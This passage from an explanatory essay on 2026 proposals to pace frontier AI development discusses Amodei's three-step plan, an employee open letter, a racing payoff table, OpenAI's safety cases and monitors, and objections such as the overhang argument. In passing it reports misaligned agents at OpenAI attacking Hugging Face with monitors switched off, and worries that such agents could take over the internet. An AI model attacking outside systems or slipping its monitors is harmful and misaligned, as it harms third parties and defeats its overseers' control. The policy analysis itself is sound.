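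Soares's argument is weakest on how much safety research must be done in sequence. He relies on the history of physics and mathematics, and his numbers are illustrative. Many people or agents could share most of the work OpenAI did after July, such as adding monitors and attacking its own defences. The AI agents that repaired known alignment failures within hours also suggest that some steps could become much shorter, though those agents started with tests that people had already built. Soares has in mind work such as finding the right concept when nobody has a test for it, and there is little evidence yet that AI systems can speed that up.

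### Proposals to slow down

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". As Fortune reports, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

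They asked the government because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. The invented numbers below show how much a company gains from each choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company keeps racing | 4 | 1 |

The company gains one more point by racing, whatever the rival does. But if both race, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A 2-point penalty for racing would change the bottom row to 2 and −1. Slowing down would then be the better choice in both columns, but the penalty works only if somebody can tell who is racing.

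OpenAI paused training twice without waiting for its rivals, so competition doesn't always prevent a company from pausing. Continuing to train a model that might attack other companies is also risky for its developer, so a pause of a week or two may be in the developer's interest. A year-long pause would be a much harder choice.

Amodei published his own plan in September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as the ones at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

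1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

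Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which would let somebody see who is racing. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

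According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would adopt outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack.

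In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for laws covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less careful rival. The exception is understandable, but every company may believe that its rival is less careful.

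AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified capability level, and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* recommends preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

The Insider reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, including training experiments. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements slow its releases. The company relies on several layers of protection because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm during training. It has also built a central system that can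 stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

If OpenAI had needed a convincing safety case for the July tests, it would have had to explain why its monitors were switched off. But OpenAI approves its own safety cases, and its board committee oversees those decisions. An outside evaluator could check whether the company would still withhold approval when a rival was about to release a better model.

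### Objections to slowing down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of AI development can protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, as Amodei has since asked them to do, but not a reason to reject limits altogether.

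Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has argued that a pause would harm alignment research, because researchers improve their methods by trying them on real models and seeing what fails. Amodei accepts a similar argument about the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show the failures that matter, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would have plenty to study during a slowdown.

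The LessWrong study mostly supports him, because little of the safety work it scored had depended on a frontier model. But that dependence was most common in control and monitoring, which the breaches have made the most urgent fields. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest in those fields. It is also stronger against a complete stop than against Amodei's plan, under which companies would continue to build new models, but more slowly.

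According to the overhang argument, a pause in training larger models could be followed by one large jump in capabilities, because chips and methods would continue to improve and developers would build up unused capacity. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. Without a pause, developers would train a model with twice as much computing power after one year and another with four times as much after two. With a two-year pause, they would go straight to four times as much. They would reach that level no earlier than without the pause, but nobody would get to study the intermediate model, which might have failed in an instructive and less harmful way.

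The size of the jump depends on what happens during the pause. Companies that can't use more chips may buy fewer, which would leave less of an overhang. Safety researchers would also have had two more years with existing models, which would most help work that has to be done in sequence. Regulators could avoid much of the jump by raising the limit in steps and requiring tests at each one. They would have to enforce those steps against companies with the chips to go faster, so the plan would only work if governments supported it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and President Trump have both spoken against a general slowdown.
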